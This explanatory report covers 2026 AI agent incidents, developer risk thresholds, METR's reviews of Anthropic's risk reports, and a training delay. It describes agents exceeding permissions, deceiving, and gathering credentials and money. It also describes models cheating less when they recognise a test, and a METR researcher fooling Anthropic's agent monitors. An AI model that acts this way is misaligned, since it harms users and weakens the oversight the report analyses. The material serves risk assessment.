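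By mid-October the list had 19 cases, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not find or disclose those two until months after they happened. Most of the 19 dated from May or June. Agents may have misbehaved less afterwards, or later cases may not have come to light.

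METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a broader catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It lists 44 cases, 25 of which involve both overstepping the task and some deception. Because it includes only known cases, it can show what kinds of misbehaviour occur but not how common they are.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Two of the investigations report how many runs they examined. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's because the models, tasks and internet access differed.

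Even within AISI's exercise, the rate differed between models, at nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions that accompany ChatGPT. These rates apply to particular setups and can't be generalized to all agents. Most of the investigated incidents also began with an instruction to hack something, which is rare in ordinary work.

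Controlled tests are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks. In a separate study, AISI found that cheating varied widely between models and that asking a model whether it had cheated was not a reliable check. Anthropic built simulations of its own incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

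### The premises of the loss-of-control argument

The incidents provide evidence from outside benchmarks for the premise that agents can sustain long pieces of work. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI's agents kept a joint operation going for days. The incidents even more strongly support the premise that people find long work hard to check. OpenAI's staff saw the message board weeks before they understood it, and Anthropic's first search missed a case.

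Another premise, that an agent which fails at long tasks can't complete a dangerous plan, now seems less reassuring. METR found that the agents on the message board achieved things that none of them would probably have managed alone. They shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A time horizon measured on one agent may therefore underestimate what many can do together, which reduces the safety margin in any inability argument based on it.

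The argument also depends on propensity, and the incidents give evidence about it. Capable agents sometimes exceed their permissions, usually because they keep pursuing a task after the permitted routes run out. The investigators did not find that the agents wanted to escape or survive, but they relied largely on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was an unreliable guide to why it acted.

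An agent can gather resources without wanting to escape. OpenAI describes agents that drifted from their tasks and collected access and login details for the group. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account. Both are small examples of what the theory of power-seeking predicts.

None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents once they noticed. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI took much longer to notice, and its agents had spread further by then. In early 2026 METR had judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it robust, and the Hugging Face break-in is consistent with that. But OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they did not need to find their own computers or hide that they were running.

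## Risk verdicts published by developers and outside evaluators

To decide whether they can safely go on building stronger models, AI developers compare incidents and test results with capability thresholds that they set in advance. They publish the verdict in a system card, which accompanies a new model, or in a longer risk report that covers several models. Outside evaluators, mainly METR, review some of these verdicts and publish their own.

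### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", if automation causes it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level at AI as useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Its "Critical" level is fully automated research. One sign of that would be developing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at a similar cost.

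| Company | Verdict on automated research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2026: below the threshold, risk low | Estimates of the speed-up from AI, its capability index, a test built from past research problems |
| OpenAI | August 2025, for GPT-5: below High | Software and research-engineering benchmarks |
| Google | October 2026: no significant acceleration | Steady growth on its own index, people involved in most code changes |

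These thresholds measure different things. A company's pace could double while people still made every important decision, which would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of Google's automation level. OpenAI's High level is the hardest to check because it depends on how good an assistant has to be. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, which sounds close to the High level. But its agents still needed help with most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so someone could argue that they weren't "highly performant" enough to reach that level.

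In its 2025 framework, Google assesses loss of control by asking whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google couldn't rule out the model undermining human control. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-replication less weight. Anthropic now treats it as one of eight ways a misaligned model could do serious harm, alongside sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code and running a lasting rogue deployment.

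### Anthropic's February verdict

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued in three steps that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect.

1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate the activities that research requires, and isn't close to it.
2. A model that can't do this poses little risk of causing a catastrophe through automated research.
3. So the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or from any weaker Anthropic model, is very low.

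METR agreed with the first and last steps but said it was uncertain about the middle one, because progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the direction of the research.

Anthropic also used AI research as a stand-in for every other field, because it is the field the company understands best. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before dangerous work in biology or hacking was, but it wanted an argument for this, such as a comparison of how well AI does against experts in each field.

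The evidence for the first step was mostly the survey of 16 employees, and METR criticised the survey's wording and coarse answers. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

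Months of public use are good evidence, since thousands of people had reasons to try. But this evidence is available only after a company releases a model, so it can't support the decision to release it, and it never exists for a model that the company keeps to itself. It also came late in this case. METR received Anthropic's extra material on 6 March and finished its review on 27 April, after Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the verdict didn't cover.

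### Anthropic's August verdict

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it for cybersecurity specialists, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, because its best tests had saturated. In February, Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in one passage and low "for the time being" in another, so the change in wording isn't clear evidence of a higher estimate.

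In its August verdict, Anthropic believes that its models can't "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" and that AI is speeding up research by a factor of less than two.

Anthropic reports results on a test called CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Each item is a problem that Anthropic's staff once solved, and the model has to find the root cause. Anthropic removed the problems Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Its best internal model, Model 2, solved 62.8% of the rest, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

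To reach 85%, Model 2 would need almost three more gains as large as its lead over Mythos Preview. However, the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview reliably solved, so Model 2's score of 62.8% is lower than its success rate on ordinary problems. If Mythos Preview reliably solved 40 of 100 original problems, and Model 2 solved those 40 plus 62.8% of the other 60, Model 2 would solve about 78 in total. The 85% mark is also Anthropic's own judgement. A diagnosis test doesn't measure the ability to choose what to work on, and somebody has already solved every problem in it, so a model could score above 85% and still be a poor replacement for senior staff.

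On the second part, the public version of the report said that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version made this claim less confidently, and that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research anywhere near that precisely. METR's later figure of 1.9 from the capability index had a far wider margin of error. It seems Anthropic couldn't tell from the August figures whether it had crossed the threshold of two. METR therefore thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it.

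By November, Cotra thought the matter was clearer. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that the threshold "has already been crossed", judging by METR's October findings and Anthropic's policy. He adds that only about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, kept the "low" rating in September. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, found that it was unlikely to fully automate AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz titled his section on that model's automated-research verdict "We Are Being Gaslit Here". METR judged full automation, while the threshold requires only a doubled pace.

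### Why a crossed threshold and a low risk can both be true

METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A model can cross the threshold and still pose low risk because the threshold is set well short of the point of danger.

Anthropic calls the doubling a "potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". The threat it has in mind is automated research that compounds, producing a thousandfold to ten-billionfold "effective scaleup" within a year. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so doubling the pace would raise it about ninefold in a year. At the old rate, a thousandfold gain would take about six years and a ten-billionfold gain about 21 years. Extra chips would supply part of any such gain, so algorithms would need to improve somewhat less than these figures imply, but a doubled pace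 would still fall well short.

The low risk also depends on what the July models could do. A faster pace brings dangerous models sooner, but it doesn't make the current ones able to act on their own, and METR still saw a lack of capability as the main thing limiting catastrophe.

So "low risk" is a statement about the present models, and "threshold crossed" is a statement about how soon that might change. They stop being compatible if the company treats the first as a reason to ignore the second. Anthropic's policy lists what it plans to finish by the time its models reach the threshold:

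- ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-funded attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and misbehaviour;
- systematic checks of Claude's tendencies, using interpretability (methods for reading what happens inside a model) and staff who try to fool the checks;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

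If Anthropic crossed the line in July, these were due in July. Mowshowitz thinks the company isn't close to finishing them and that they wouldn't be enough anyway. He expects that if any leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. Anthropic did update this threshold in its August report. In February the key question had been whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and the new threshold is based on the pace of progress. The change isn't necessarily in bad faith, and it answers METR's criticism that progress could speed up before full automation. But the new threshold is easier to dispute, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

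### Verdicts on loss of control

METR's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025 was its first to combine ability tests with evidence about whether a model was trying its best. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by dramatically speeding up AI research, replicating itself or sabotaging AI developers. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, well below the level that would raise concern about these risks.

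A low score is reassuring only if the model wasn't holding back. METR therefore had AI systems read GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. Those cases strengthen the conclusion because they show that GPT-5 often wrote down what it was doing when it misbehaved, so it would probably have written down a plan to fail on purpose too. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for METR, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

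For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive for a minimal rogue deployment. The motive was mostly ordinary; for example, an agent might seek extra computers to finish a hard task.

One reason METR didn't rate the danger higher was that the agents lacked the stealth and strategic judgement to hide a large deployment, or to keep one running while a company tried to shut it down. METR also knew of no agent that had seriously tried to gain long-term power outside artificial tests.

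Monitoring was another, weaker reason. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that watches the company's agents. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that fooling them would be very hard for current models, which generally have to write out their plans.

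This reassurance depends on companies reading that reasoning, which OpenAI wasn't doing during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents in those tests didn't need the stealth that METR had found lacking, because nobody read their reasoning for days.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Its argument sorts misalignment into three kinds: what the company already knows about, hidden problems that affect most of a model's behaviour, and hidden problems that appear only in certain situations. For each kind it estimates:

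risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

If there is a 1% chance of a hidden problem and safeguards stop 90% of the harm, the risk is 0.1% of the full harm. Mowshowitz accepts the formula behind this calculation as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic is least confident about problems that appear only in certain situations, where its argument relies heavily on experience with earlier models.

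The last term depends on monitoring, which has gaps. Automatic monitors flag suspicious sessions, and a second stage removes false alarms before staff read about 50 sessions a week. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. This matters less if an agent misbehaves often, since some cases would still reach staff, but it matters a lot if the second stage always discards the same kind of misbehavior.

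METR reviewed this part of the report too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because it used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

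### What a reassuring verdict depends on

Every verdict that a model lacks some ability assumes that the evaluators drew out its best performance. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, while the developer's staff can spend months learning what a model does well. When METR couldn't find an upper limit for Mythos 5, it relied partly on the trend in earlier models. Trends are a poor guide to sudden jumps in ability, which is when evaluators most need an upper limit.

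Surveying staff does not replace thorough elicitation. METR was especially sceptical that respondents to Anthropic's February survey could judge how much elicitation might improve the performance of a model they hadn't used much.

A verdict also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In an experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model cheated a lot on a coding test that was impossible to pass honestly. When the researchers described the same exercise as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often stated in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. The version without this training cheated about as often either way. Training that rewards high scores can therefore teach a model to behave better on tests for cheating than it does elsewhere.

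Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a misaligned model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test exposes a misaligned model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But if a misaligned model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only from 5% to about 4%.

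Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment checks, though it acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks test awareness matters most in the worst case, since a dangerous model has the most reason to behave well in tests. The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that its models are bad at acting covertly. In its tests, the models struggled to disguise their actions, leave things out of their written reasoning, or reason without writing their thoughts down. But a model skilled at concealment could have hidden that skill. Anthropic concedes that if its claim about covert action is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

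Another of Anthropic's checks has the same limitation. Anthropic knows of simple ways to switch off its internal monitoring, but neither Mythos 5 nor Model 2 mentioned them when asked to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. The check can't distinguish a model that didn't know about these methods from one that knew and wanted to keep them available.

Reading a model's reasoning is the main defence against deliberate underperformance, and it gets less reliable if training shapes that reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A model that learns which thoughts score badly may stop writing them down but still behave the same way.

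Outsiders also need to know which models exist. Anthropic used Model 2 internally and, according to Axios, had no plan to release it. Model 2 was only about a month ahead of the released models on Anthropic's capability index, but it led by much more on CoBench. Mowshowitz guesses that the company specialised it for internal work. Evaluators who relied on public models and general benchmarks would have missed most of what made Model 2 relevant to automated research.

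Findings go out of date even when evaluators have good access to a model. METR wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using an early version, and published them on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic publishes risk reports about every six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon more than triples between reports.

The terms of METR's access have improved. Anthropic could veto publication of the February review, a power METR wanted removed. For METR's review of the automated-research section, published in November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information. Wider access has made METR's verdicts better informed, but the redactions keep them hard to verify. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the company's governance, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it didn't do so for the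 August report.

### The training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presented the delay as a voluntary first step towards the kind of law he wants, which would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development.

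Anthropic delayed the model mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. He didn't tie it to the research threshold either, although Anthropic had planned to improve both its security and its alignment checks by the time it reached that threshold. The company decided for itself that its standards weren't high enough for the next model, and it could have decided otherwise.

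Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay targets the feedback loop by keeping each new model from helping to build the next one right away. Amodei suggests that a future law start with a delay of 60 to 90 days.

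The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much difference these measures would make, and Lifland gives the model's median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
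| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the effect is clearly much shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and also improves models. The waiting period has a larger effect because it would apply to each new model. The estimates assume that companies keep it up throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The ranges of possible outcomes behind the estimates are also very wide.

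Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's figure, because Amodei was considering how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much time it gives everyone else. The delay may also give them more than two or three days if better security keeps the next model's weights from being stolen, which the forecast doesn't try to account for.

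Lifland welcomed the waiting period and called 14 days "non-negligible", but he wanted a longer one. He and Amodei disagree more fundamentally about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. No American company is that many years ahead of China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.
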